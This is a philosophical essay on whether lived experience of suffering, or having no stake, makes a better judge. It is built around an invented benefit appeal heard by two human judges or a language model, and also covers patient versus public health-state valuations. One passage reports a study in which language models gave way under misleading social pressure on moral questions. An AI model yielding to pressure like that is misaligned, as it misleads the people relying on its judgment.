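# Lived experience, vulnerability and stakes as sources of moral knowledge

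## Three claims about experience and moral judgment

Philosophers, lawyers and patients disagree about who is well placed to judge a harm. One tradition values lived experience, meaning what a person has undergone rather than what she has heard or read. On this view, somebody who has been ill or poor can see things about illness or poverty that a healthy and comfortable judge will miss. A rival tradition looks for a judge with no stake in the matter, meaning nothing to gain or lose from the decision or from being wrong. This old dispute now extends to language models, because people bring them moral questions. These models are AI systems trained first to predict text and then to answer in preferred ways. They have no human body or life, and their material on suffering comes from what people have written.

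Mrs Hallam, an invented claimant, is fifty-three and used to work in a hospital laundry. For six years she has had pain in her lower back and legs, and on most days she cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The agency refused her application for a disability benefit. Her scans show nothing, and the assessor noted that she sat through a forty-minute interview without visible distress. She appeals, and there are three candidates to hear the case. Judge Adair had chronic pain for several years after a road accident. Judge Brandt has never had worse than a week of backache. The third candidate is a language model, which would receive the whole file: the claim form, the doctors' letters, the assessor's report and a transcript of what Mrs Hallam said at the hearing.

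The machine judge is the least realistic part of this. According to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help with a backlog of 600,000 disability claims, but a department official told Congress that a trained employee decides every claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out benefit claims for review, and that the department also promises its staff will make the decisions.

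### What experience might give a judge

People who would rather have Judge Adair tend to give several reasons at once, and the reasons come apart.

The knowledge claim is that experience supplies facts that others lack. Adair remembers sitting through meetings with a calm face and then spending two days in bed. To her the assessor's note is weak evidence, while Brandt may well take it as strong. Some of what Adair has is easy to put into words, and Brandt could get it from a decent pamphlet. Some of it may not be. Philosophers speak of phenomenal knowledge, which is knowing what an experience is like for the one who has it, and they dispute how much of that words can pass on. (Standpoint theory makes a related claim about social position, though it asks for a critical understanding worked out from the position and not just for the position itself.)

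The weighing claim is that only a being to whom things matter can give harms their proper weight. Even if everybody agrees on how much pain Mrs Hallam has and what it stops her doing, somebody must still decide how much that counts against, say, the cost of paying people who could work. The claim gives Adair no obvious advantage over Brandt, who has never had chronic pain but has been hurt and has been frightened for his children.

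The authority claim is that only someone who shares our condition has the standing to judge us, however good an outsider's judgment might be. Moral authority, in this sense, is whatever makes a person's moral words deserve a hearing beyond their being correct. Who has it depends on what "our condition" means. If it means chronic pain, Brandt does not qualify. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend a wider version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be open to the impact of such decisions, an ideal they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could have been on trial themselves. Brandt passes this test because his own spine may fail next year, and he would then be applying for the same benefit. A language model fails it because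 it will never need to apply. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a related argument against machines as moral authorities.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, pain might teach things that no document can, even if a published scale of severity is good enough for the weighing and a lawful appointment gives a judge all the standing needed. In that case, Adair has an advantage, and the language model lacks some facts because it has never been in pain. Brandt and many human judges lack them for the same reason, which is a problem for anyone who uses the knowledge claim to rule out only machines.

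Suppose instead that everything worth knowing about pain can be put into words and lawful appointment still confers standing, but only a being to whom things matter can do the weighing. Adair and Brandt then do equally well. The language model fails if nothing matters to it, however many accounts of back pain it was trained on.

Suppose a machine had all the facts and weighed them without fault. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, consider a similar case and hold that there would still be reason for humans to make certain decisions. The machine's only failing would then be that it does not share Mrs Hallam's exposure to what it decides. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they say no one could automate even in principle. This makes their objection slightly less clear, because it could express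 either of two worries. One is that a machine would reach merciless decisions. That worry belongs with the weighing claim, and a machine that reliably reached merciful decisions would go some way to meeting it. The other is that mercy has to come from someone who could have been in the dock, in which case no record of good decisions would help.

A researcher can test the knowledge claim, at least roughly, by checking whether people who have had a condition estimate its effects better than people who have not. The accuracy of those estimates is not evidence for or against the authority claim.

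### How a language model is made

Which of these failings a language model has depends on what it is. Its makers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, in effect a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers, across the whole body of text, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

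The system produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write the text so far as c_t = (w_1, …, w_t) and the probability distribution the network supplies for the next token as P(· | c_t). The system draws w_{t+1} from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. After "the pain was so bad I could not get out of", the word "bed" will get a high probability because so many people have written similar sentences.

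A network at this stage will continue any kind of text. Post-training turns it into something that answers questions. People write sample answers for it to imitate, or say which of two answers they prefer, and the network is adjusted to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also work from a written statement of what they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the values and character the company is aiming for. It gives itself a crucial role in training, but warns that the methods are imperfect and the model's behaviour may not match those aims.

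So anything a language model produces about back pain comes from people's words and from their preferences for one way of answering over another. The model has no living body, and it had no childhood in which to learn what a fall feels like before having a word for it. It also has no death of its own to anticipate in the way Mrs Hallam does. Askell and colleagues note that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as multiple instances at once. It is hard to say which event would count as its death.

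Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgment, some of which match the claims above. People bring remembered episodes to a case, where a language model has only statistical associations, which is a version of the knowledge claim. People also have emotions and goals, and they suffer for their mistakes in their relationships and livelihoods, whereas a model's errors have no repercussions for it. That is close to the weighing claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also deny that such systems form any model of the world, at any scale, which seems too strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed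 when the experimenters altered that representation. This is evidence against the view that such systems only associate words, but it doesn't show that a network feels anything or challenge the point that a language model has no past of its own.

Whether a language model feels anything is unsettled. Some theorists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever its material, so they allow that a machine could have it. Others tie it to metabolism and living bodies. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the day were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. They also report a more recent survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The philosophers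 answered before today's chatbots existed, and polls record opinions without giving reasons for them. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since a system built from human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. Anthropic's stated position is that Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was entertaining the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness.

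This uncertainty affects the three claims differently. If a language model did feel something, the weighing claim might no longer exclude it. The knowledge claim could still exclude it, because there is little reason to expect its feelings to resemble the pain of a bad back. The stakes claim would also still apply, because the model could not lose a disability benefit.

### Having no stake as an advantage

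The model's situation, treated so far as a deficit, can also be seen as an advantage. Judge Adair recovered and went back to work. She may see her old self in Mrs Hallam and believe her too readily, or she may decide that anyone can do what she did. Judge Brandt pays taxes, has many other cases and does not want a higher court to overturn him. The language model has no body, pays no taxes and has no career. If stakes distort judgment, a judge without any has one fewer source of error. Some moral theories build on this idea, notably those that define right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial.

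*Claude's Constitution* makes a similar point. Askell and colleagues observe that a person anxious about failing often behaves worse than a self-assured one, because "fear distorts judgment", and they hope that Claude can work without a sense of scarcity or threat. They offer no measurement to show that designing Claude this way works.

Removing one source of error still leaves the others. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that nine language models, tested under misleading social pressure, all gave way more often on moral questions than on factual ones. More capable models did no better on the moral questions. Before any pressure, accuracy on the moral questions averaged 50.3%, about what guessing would give. The answer key may therefore be a poor guide to moral truth, and the result is better evidence about steadiness than about correctness. Mrs Hallam still needs a steady judge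 if the agency's lawyer is insistent, and a judge with nothing to gain from pleasing the lawyer might give way anyway.

Errors can also come from the data. IBTimes UK reported that, according to a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier tools at the Department for Work and Pensions disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. The tools had nothing to gain from doing so. A model's makers also have stakes, even if the model has none. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it brings out in Claude.

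### Being right, understanding why, and being entitled to decide

If the language model allows Mrs Hallam's appeal and this is the right result, it does not follow that the model understood the case or should have been used to decide it.

Correctness is a property of the verdict, so a clerk who allowed every appeal that arrived on a Tuesday would still get some of them right. Understanding is a grasp of what makes the verdict right, and it shows when the details change. The judge's view should change if Mrs Hallam had gone dancing on the evening of the interview, but not if the file had put the same facts in other words. Entitlement is a matter of who may decide. A law professor in the public gallery may see the answer before Judge Brandt does, but only the judge's ruling settles the case. It does so even when he is wrong, which is why Mrs Hallam would have to appeal again and could not ignore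 him.

Researchers who test language models on ethics have mostly measured correctness. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Researchers asked for justifications in only 33. Almost all the papers used scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stood out, and just three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. That ability may be the one that matters in Mrs Hallam's case, because the useful question is what state she was in on the day after the interview, and nobody asked her.

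High scores can also mislead. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models achieved "superhuman" results on ethics datasets, but the experimenters could flip the verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Those models are long out of date, so the study is poor evidence about current ones, but the difficulty it exposed remains. It is hard to tell from a good answer alone whether a system worked through the moral question or reproduced a pattern from its training text, a difficulty Freire and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

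Entitlement to decide is a separate matter, and people seem to treat it as one. According to the review of earlier studies in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people often rate a language model's moral advice as more balanced or empathetic than a human's, yet remain reluctant to give machines moral authority. These views are consistent if giving good advice is different from having the right to decide. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) offers one explanation. People who talk to each other keep track of what each has committed to, but a language model does not, so its outputs enter this practice only as things for people to assess. On that account, Mrs Hallam can hold Judge Brandt to his reasons in a way that she cannot hold the model to its output. Other philosophers would disagree and say that a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent.

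Both benefits departments promise that a human will decide, and more than one of these worries could explain that promise. It may rest on doubts about accuracy. FedScoop cites an inspector general's report on 8,000 automated decisions or letters at the Department of Veterans Affairs that left out findings in the claimant's favour. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect reasons of this sort to weaken as the technology improves. If the departments still had humans decide after the machines had become more accurate, they would need a different kind of reason, most obviously the authority claim.

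## What undergoing suffering teaches

If years of pain taught Judge Adair something that Judge Brandt could not have read in a pamphlet, we should be able to say what it was. Philosophers usually approach this question with a thought experiment about colour. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about it, including which wavelengths reach the eye and how the nerves, lungs and vocal cords then produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colour. Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns what seeing colour is like. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that there is more to know than that.

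Jackson was attacking physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, and most of the later debate is about whether he succeeded. The smaller claim that Mary learns something matters more for judging harms. Jackson meant it to cover bodily sensations too, and "the hurtfulness of pains" comes first on his list of what physical information leaves out. Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story with a Mary who has congenital insensitivity to pain, a real condition in which a person cannot feel pain. This Mary knows the whole physiology of pain, works out a cure, takes it, and then burns her hand.

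### What Mary gains when she burns her hand

In 1982 Jackson answered that she learns a new fact. On that view, a judge who had never felt pain would lack a fact about Mrs Hallam that no amount of medical evidence could supply. A complete record of how the pain changes her behaviour could not supply it either, because Jackson counts that as physical information too. He later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia* he holds that his original argument fails and that, in our world, somebody with enough physical information could in principle deduce even the redness of red. This is not much help to the judge, whose file on Mrs Hallam is far from a complete physical description of her.

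Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, gives a different answer, which he credits to Laurence Nemirow. In his example, somebody who tastes Vegemite, a yeast spread, for the first time gains the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict by imagining it whether she would want more Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, adds the ability to remember the taste. He denies that she gains information, meaning anything that rules out possibilities. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that most commentators wrongly take this as a denial that knowing what an experience is like involves knowing any facts.

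Lewis illustrates the point with a machine. One half is a data bank that stores what people tell it and reasons with it. The other half makes a template of any pattern it meets so that it can recognise the pattern again. Lewis says that if the machine has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability rather than information, or at most lacks the information in usable form. On this account, a judge without pain could know everything about Mrs Hallam's case and still be unable to imagine sitting through the forty-minute interview with her back pain. This matters less if the judge can reach the same answer another way, such as by asking a pain specialist what people in Mrs Hallam's state are like the next day. Abilities also fade, so Judge Adair, who has been well for some time, may be less able to imagine such pain than she supposes.

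Earl Conee proposed a third answer in 1994, that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience of seeing red. A person can know every fact about Lisbon and still not know Lisbon, because she has never been there. Similarly, Mary knew all the facts about seeing red before she had the experience. On this view, a judge who has never felt pain might lack only acquaintance with it, and not any facts or skills. Such a judge could answer every question about Mrs Hallam's pain correctly. The lack of acquaintance is real, but it is hard to see how it would lead to a wrong decision.

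Mørch thinks Mary also learns why people try to avoid pain. Her example is Maya, who knows little science and does not know that pain makes people avoid it. After stepping on a nail once, Maya can immediately predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling. A defender of Lewis could say that evolution gave us this predictive ability. Mørch replies that this would explain Maya's prediction but not her understanding. Prediction may be enough for a judge, though. Someone who has never felt pain has to learn from many cases what Maya learned from stepping on one nail, and a language model's training text contains a great many cases.

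### From how pain feels to how bad it is

None of this is moral knowledge yet, but Kahane (2009) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that an agent who first feels pain gains new normative knowledge. Mørch summarises this as learning why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, similarly argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Lee invites doubters, presumably not seriously, to press a hand against a hot skillet and consider whether the pain is bad.

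An argument in favour of Judge Adair can start from here:

1. How bad a pain is depends on how it feels.
2. A person can know how a pain feels only by feeling it.
3. So a person can know how bad a pain is only by feeling it.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The temperature of a room depends on how its molecules are moving, but anybody can read a thermometer without knowing what a molecule is. The argument needs another premise, that people can find out how bad a pain is only by knowing how it feels. Lee's main thesis doesn't supply this premise, because it makes knowing how pain feels sufficient, but not necessary, for knowing that it is bad.

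Lee does assert a version of the extra premise at one point. Someone with a purely functional concept of pain thinks of it only as the state that injury causes and that makes people wince and pull away. Lee holds that this concept would arguably not be enough to know a priori, by reflection alone, that pain is bad, and concludes that a person must know how pain feels to know that it is bad. But this reasoning covers only reflection, and there are other ways to find out, such as asking people who have been in pain. Elsewhere Lee claims more cautiously that someone who does not know how an experience feels cannot know its value, at least by the route the thesis describes.

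Premise 1 holds even though some patients report feeling pain that they do not find unpleasant. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* notes that the scientific literature contains numerous such patients. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek in explaining these cases by dividing ordinary pain into a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness. These patients have only the sensation. The badness of pain would then depend on the unpleasantness, which is still part of how the experience feels.

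Another worry is that pain might be bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that even if undisliked pain is not bad in itself, it does not follow that dislike alone makes pain bad. Lee adds that if people dislike pain because it hurts, the hurting still explains why it is bad. If both were wrong and only dislike counted, Mrs Hallam's choices would give a judge without pain good evidence of how bad hers is, because they show what she will give up to avoid it.

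Even if it is true, Premise 1 covers only part of the harm. In *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, Mitchell describes a torturer drilling into a tooth. Besides the unpleasantness of the pain, the victim has a damaged tooth and a good deal of fear. Mrs Hallam has lost her job and presumably much of her income, and a judge can learn about those losses from a bank statement. Lee also limits the thesis to the goodness and badness of experiences and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do about them. Judge Adair could know back pain very well and still not know how much public money should go to people who have it.

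### How far one pain reaches

Premise 2 is too strong, because people can work out what some experiences are like from others they have had. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* gives the example of an avocado-raspberry milkshake. Somebody who knows both tastes may be able to infer the combination without drinking it. Jackson mentions an older case from David Hume, in which a person who has seen some shades of blue works out what another shade would look like. Judge Brandt has had a week of backache, so he has something to start from, unlike a being that had never felt anything. But he may imagine six years of it badly, since someone with a week of backache usually expects it to end soon.

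Read strictly, Premise 2 would also disqualify Judge Adair, who has felt her own pain but never Mrs Hallam's. Jackson draws a distinction that helps her. He imagines Fred, who sees a colour nobody else can see, and supposes that surgeons learn to give other people Fred's kind of visual system. Those people would find out what the extra colour is like, but not what it is like to be Fred. Adair can likewise know a kind of pain without being Mrs Hallam.

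She still needs evidence, as Brandt does, to decide whether Mrs Hallam's pain is of that kind. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* points out that visible signs are neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. A stoic may hide pain, and a good actor can fake it. The signs can still make pain more or less likely, as a high fever makes flu more likely, and someone who had never been in pain could learn to weigh them well.

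Having felt pain does not guarantee that a person will recognise it in others. According to a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, infants commonly had surgery, including open-heart surgery, without pain relief until the mid-1980s. The doctors who operated on them had surely all felt pain themselves.

### Ranking pains and condemning torture

The extra premise, that nobody can find out how bad a pain is without knowing how it feels, is least plausible when the task is to rank pains. Mørch's Mary, before her cure, could learn from other people that kidney stones hurt more than a stubbed toe. Lee describes a similar case for colour, in which a geometrical model represents how alike two colour experiences are by how close together they lie. The model contains only structure, and the same structure could represent things that are not experiences. A ranking of pains is also a structure, and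 Mary could memorise it. She would know that some people with the pains ranked worst want to die, but she would not know what any of the ranked pains feels like.

Mary could also know that torture is wrong. Almost everyone who knows this has never been tortured. She might take a survivor's word for it, which philosophers call moral testimony. She might also understand why it is wrong. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) reports Alison Hills's view that moral understanding is an ability to reason from the relevant considerations to a moral verdict and explain the connection, and that people can acquire it without suffering the wrong themselves. Mary could explain that torture uses a person's own body to break her will, and that victims beg for it to stop. If Kahane is right, however, she would not fully grasp why the pain itself is bad until she had burned her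 hand.

### Mill's competent judges

Any ranking that Mary learns has to come from somebody. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. He took a similar view of pains, and thought the only way to tell which of two is more acute is to ask people familiar with both. Mill's test relies on people with experience to make the comparison, but a judge who has never been ill can still use their verdict.

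One weakness of relying on people who have experienced the conditions being compared is that there are so few of them. A benefits agency may have to compare chronic back pain with severe depression, epilepsy and the loss of a hand. Some people have had two of these, but hardly anyone has had all four. Those who have had two seldom had both at their worst at the same time, so they have to rely on memory for at least one of them.

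The other weakness is that experience changes the judge. As Vanello explains, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person what that type of experience is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also alters her sense of who she is. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires may recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Suppose that Judge Adair lived for hill-walking before her accident and would have called years of chronic pain unbearable. Looking back, having taken up chess, she calls them bad but liveable. She now knows more and wants different things, and we cannot tell from her vote how much each contributed to her change of view.

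Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry and conversation end up preferring drink and idleness. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the better pleasures. That may be true of some of them, but he could use the same reply to dismiss anyone whose preference contradicts his view, so he needs a way to identify lost capacity that does not depend on what people prefer. Health services face this difficulty in practice, because patients and healthy people often rate the same condition differently.

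### Other things that suffering might teach

Michael Brady argues that suffering teaches more than how it feels. In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), he treats suffering as an unpleasant experience that the sufferer minds having, and argues that people need some of it to become wise and to develop virtues such as fortitude and compassion. Elsewhere he has argued that emotions keep a person's attention on whatever caused them and so push her to understand it. His view is plausible, but it is partly a claim about what usually happens to people who suffer, and experiments on compassion are a better guide to that than philosophical argument.

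Vanello makes a narrower claim about people who have been wronged. They have to fit the wrong into the story of their lives, and doing so hurts. Vanello argues that this pain is part of what makes the wrong wrong, and that a bystander cannot understand it in the same way. Vanello's example is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom a senior academic repeatedly molested. She developed back and neck pains, left her job and applied for unemployment benefit. When the claims investigator asked why she had left, she was ashamed and could not find words for what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed.

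Wood knew better than anyone what those years had been like, but this did not help her explain them. She did not yet have the term "sexual harassment". According to Vanello, people form concepts like this one by comparing similar experiences and working out what they have in common, and anybody can then learn to use them. Vanello also quotes Avishai Margalit's remark that survivors of evil can all attest to their suffering but are "far from equal" in their ability to explain it to others. So whoever hears Mrs Hallam's appeal should not expect her to describe her pain well just because she has had it for six years.

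Suffering's hold on attention can also be a disadvantage. Someone in severe pain has little attention left for anything else, and much of what she learns will be about her own case. Hester (2024) argues in *Sight Beyond Site* that people feel the effects of an oppressive social system but no one experiences the whole system, and that understanding it takes abstract reasoning. Mrs Hallam knows what her interview was like, but she would need the agency's records to find out whether it turns down most people whose scans show nothing. Judge Adair's own case may also mislead her if she expects everyone to recover as she did.

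Between human judges, the argument from feeling to badness supports at most a difference in how fully and in how much detail they understand pain. Judge Brandt has been in pain, so he can reason from that to pain he hasn't felt, and he can learn more by asking people who have had it worse. For a being that had never felt anything, the argument comes closer to ruling out understanding, though only of a narrow kind. If language models feel nothing, and if Jackson's later view gives them no other way to know what pain is like, they do not know it. If Kahane is also right, they cannot fully grasp why pain is bad. They could still have good evidence that Mrs Hallam's pain is severe, and worse than that of a claimant whose appeal succeeded last week.

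The bar could affect a decision when the evidence is incomplete and the judge has to think of what to ask. Judge Adair would ask about the day after the interview because she remembers her own days like that. A language model might ask the same question if enough people had written about such days.

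## How patients and outsiders rate the same illness

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between a drug for migraine and a drug that gives cancer patients another year. To compare them, economists need a number for how bad each condition is. Mill would have asked people with experience of illness, but most countries ask the general public, whose answers often differ from those of patients.

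### Trading years for health

The time trade-off is a common way to get the number. An interviewer asks a woman to imagine living for ten years with a condition and then dying, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until she finds the two equally good. If that length is x years, the condition has a value of x/10, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

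Suppose people with a certain back condition judge ten years with it to be as good as seven years in full health, while members of the public who imagine having it say five. The condition is then valued at 0.7 by patients and 0.5 by the public. Economists multiply these values by time to get quality-adjusted life years, so ten years with the condition count as 7 or 5, and ten years in full health count as 10. A cure that lasts ten years therefore gains 10 − 7 = 3 quality-adjusted life years on the patients' figure and 10 − 5 = 5 on the public's.

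Using patients' ratings can therefore lower the calculated value of a cure. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, and its threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted year (NICE, 2026). At the top of that range, the cure would justify spending £105,000 on each patient if NICE used the patients' figure and £175,000 if it used the public's.

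The effect reverses for a treatment that saves lives. If heart surgery gives someone with the back condition ten more years of life but does not improve her back, it gains 7 quality-adjusted years on the patients' figure and 5 on the public's. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 papers on whose values to use. Writers on both sides claimed that their choice protects patients, and both can be right about different treatments.

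The same arithmetic now affects NICE, which measures health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and a "value set", built from a survey of the public, turns their answers into a number. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran 39 funding decisions with a new value set that rates nearly all states of ill health higher than the old one did. The health gain from non-cancer treatments that improved life without lengthening it fell by 37.5% on average, while the gain from cancer treatments rose by 12.5%.

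Both value sets come from the public rather than from patients, but switching to patients' values would push the results in the same direction if it raised the ratings. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cautions that only 11 of the decisions were of the kind that lost out, and NICE does not expect a significant effect on patients' access to such treatments. NICE confirmed in August that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's trade body.

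### How far apart the ratings are

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described the "disability paradox", in which many people with serious disabilities say they live well though outsiders expect the opposite. They interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. It also mentions an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them still disabled to some degree, called their health good or excellent. These figures are higher than many people would guess, but they don't measure the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings, because no outsiders rated the same lives.

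Studies that compare the two groups find a smaller difference than the paradox suggests. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) pooled 30 of them and found that patients gave higher values, but the difference was small, much smaller than the 0.2 in the example above. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 articles and found no significant difference.

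How patients' ratings compare with the public's seems to depend largely on whether patients are rating their own health. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, though patients gave lower values than the public when the researchers used the time trade-off. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own health and the public rated a description. This makes sense, because patients who read a description of somebody else's illness have to imagine it too, as Mrs Hallam would if the agency asked her to rate epilepsy.

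The gap also varies with the condition, and pain is an important exception. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that in Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, the people who rated their lives less well often reported pain and fatigue. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, offers a reason. People come to treat a handicap as a fixed fact of their lives and can still have good experiences, but constant pain, fatigue or being unable to communicate gets in the way of having good experiences at all.

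Depression probably does the same. In 2012 Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared the public's time trade-off values with people's reports of their own well-being. Anxiety and depression reduced reported well-being more than the public's values implied, and trouble with walking reduced it less. An agency therefore shouldn't assume from the disability paradox that Mrs Hallam has got used to her back trouble.

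### Why the ratings differ

One explanation is that outsiders imagine illness inaccurately. When asked about life in a wheelchair, they think of stairs and running, and forget that they could still have conversations and watch television. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. Outsiders also tend to picture the early days of an illness. Dolan, quoted by Helgesson and colleagues, says that people concentrate on the worst effects of a change in health and on the immediate ones, which are the same for many conditions.

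Patients may also have adapted, so that their lives really are better than outsiders expect. In a 2002 paper included in the review, Paul Menzel and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair sport. Other people get better at using the abilities they still have, or find new goals.

Menzel and colleagues list less welcome kinds of adaptation too. Some patients deny how ill they are, some forget what full health was like, and some expect less. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can get. The standard example is a happy slave who prefers slavery to freedom. Most of us would not take his word that slavery is good for him. Similarly, a patient may sincerely say that being housebound is fine and still be missing a great deal.

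Finally, patients may come to use the scale differently. A man who called his health 7 out of 10 before an illness may say 7 again afterwards, because 10 now means a day on which he can get to the shops. Researchers call this response shift. Outsiders also have trouble with the scale. Peter Ubel and colleagues point out that healthy people see paralysis down one side of the body as equally terrible with or without loss of speech, while patients see a large difference. If so, Judge Brandt may be bad at telling which of two very ill claimants is worse off.

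Some experiments help separate these explanations. If patients had only changed how they use the scale, their moods from hour to hour should be about as low as outsiders expect. In 2005 Jason Riis, George Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods for a week, whenever a handheld computer prompted them. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people greatly underestimated dialysis patients' moods. The test isn't conclusive, because mood ratings use a scale too, but "how do you feel now?" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "how good is your life?"

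The time trade-off offers another check, since a year is the same length for everyone, but it has its own distortions. Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) note in *Time trade-off with someone to live for* that some people consider other parts of their lives when they answer. A mother may refuse to give up any years because of her children, and her answer will make the illness look mild.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes from the research that changes in how people use the scale cannot be the main reason for the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings. But Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think it more likely that most of the differences come from the measurement methods.

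Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tried to find out whether healthy people misjudge life with a disability because of the focusing illusion or because they fail to foresee adaptation. They asked healthy people to rate such a life before and after a short exercise. Ratings rose when people thought about how they had got over earlier upheavals, but not when exercises drew their attention to the parts of life a disability doesn't affect. Outsiders' main mistake may therefore be forgetting how much people adjust.

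Healthy adaptation is harder to tell from lowered expectations, because both can leave a patient cheerful. One approach is to ask people who have recovered, as Dylan Smith, Ubel and colleagues did in 2006 with colostomies, in which surgeons divert the bowel to a bag outside the body. People whose colostomy had been reversed rated life with one lower than people who still had one. Perhaps recovery showed them what they had been missing. Or perhaps, once well, they could no longer imagine how they had managed, which would be an example of what psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. Either way, the finding is a problem for Judge Adair, because as a former patient she may now rate chronic pain more as Brandt does than as she did when she had it.

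Adaptation also has limits. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's well-being declined over the long term after they became disabled. Life satisfaction tended to fall more steeply for people who became disabled when young or old than for those who became disabled in mid-life.

### Whose number to use

The most common argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. Dolan and Daniel Kahneman add that people adapt to changes but often underestimate how much they will. In their view, a health service should care about how well the lives of ill people go, and what the public wants to avoid is a poor guide to that.

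Defenders of public values reply that the public pays. Taxpayers are in effect buying insurance before they know which illness they will get. Some appeal to the veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules without knowing which of the people affected you will be. Others say that patients have a stake in the result and will exaggerate.

Helgesson and colleagues object that the argument from payment concerns who should decide how to spend the money, which is a separate question from whether a value is accurate. The argument is a form of the authority claim, and someone could accept it and still think that patients know better how bad their illness is. The worry about stakes does concern accuracy, but the evidence is mostly against it. Patients who wanted more money for a cure would rate their condition as worse than it is, yet patients often rate their condition as better than the public does.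 That may be because few of them know what the figure is for, and some might answer differently if they did.

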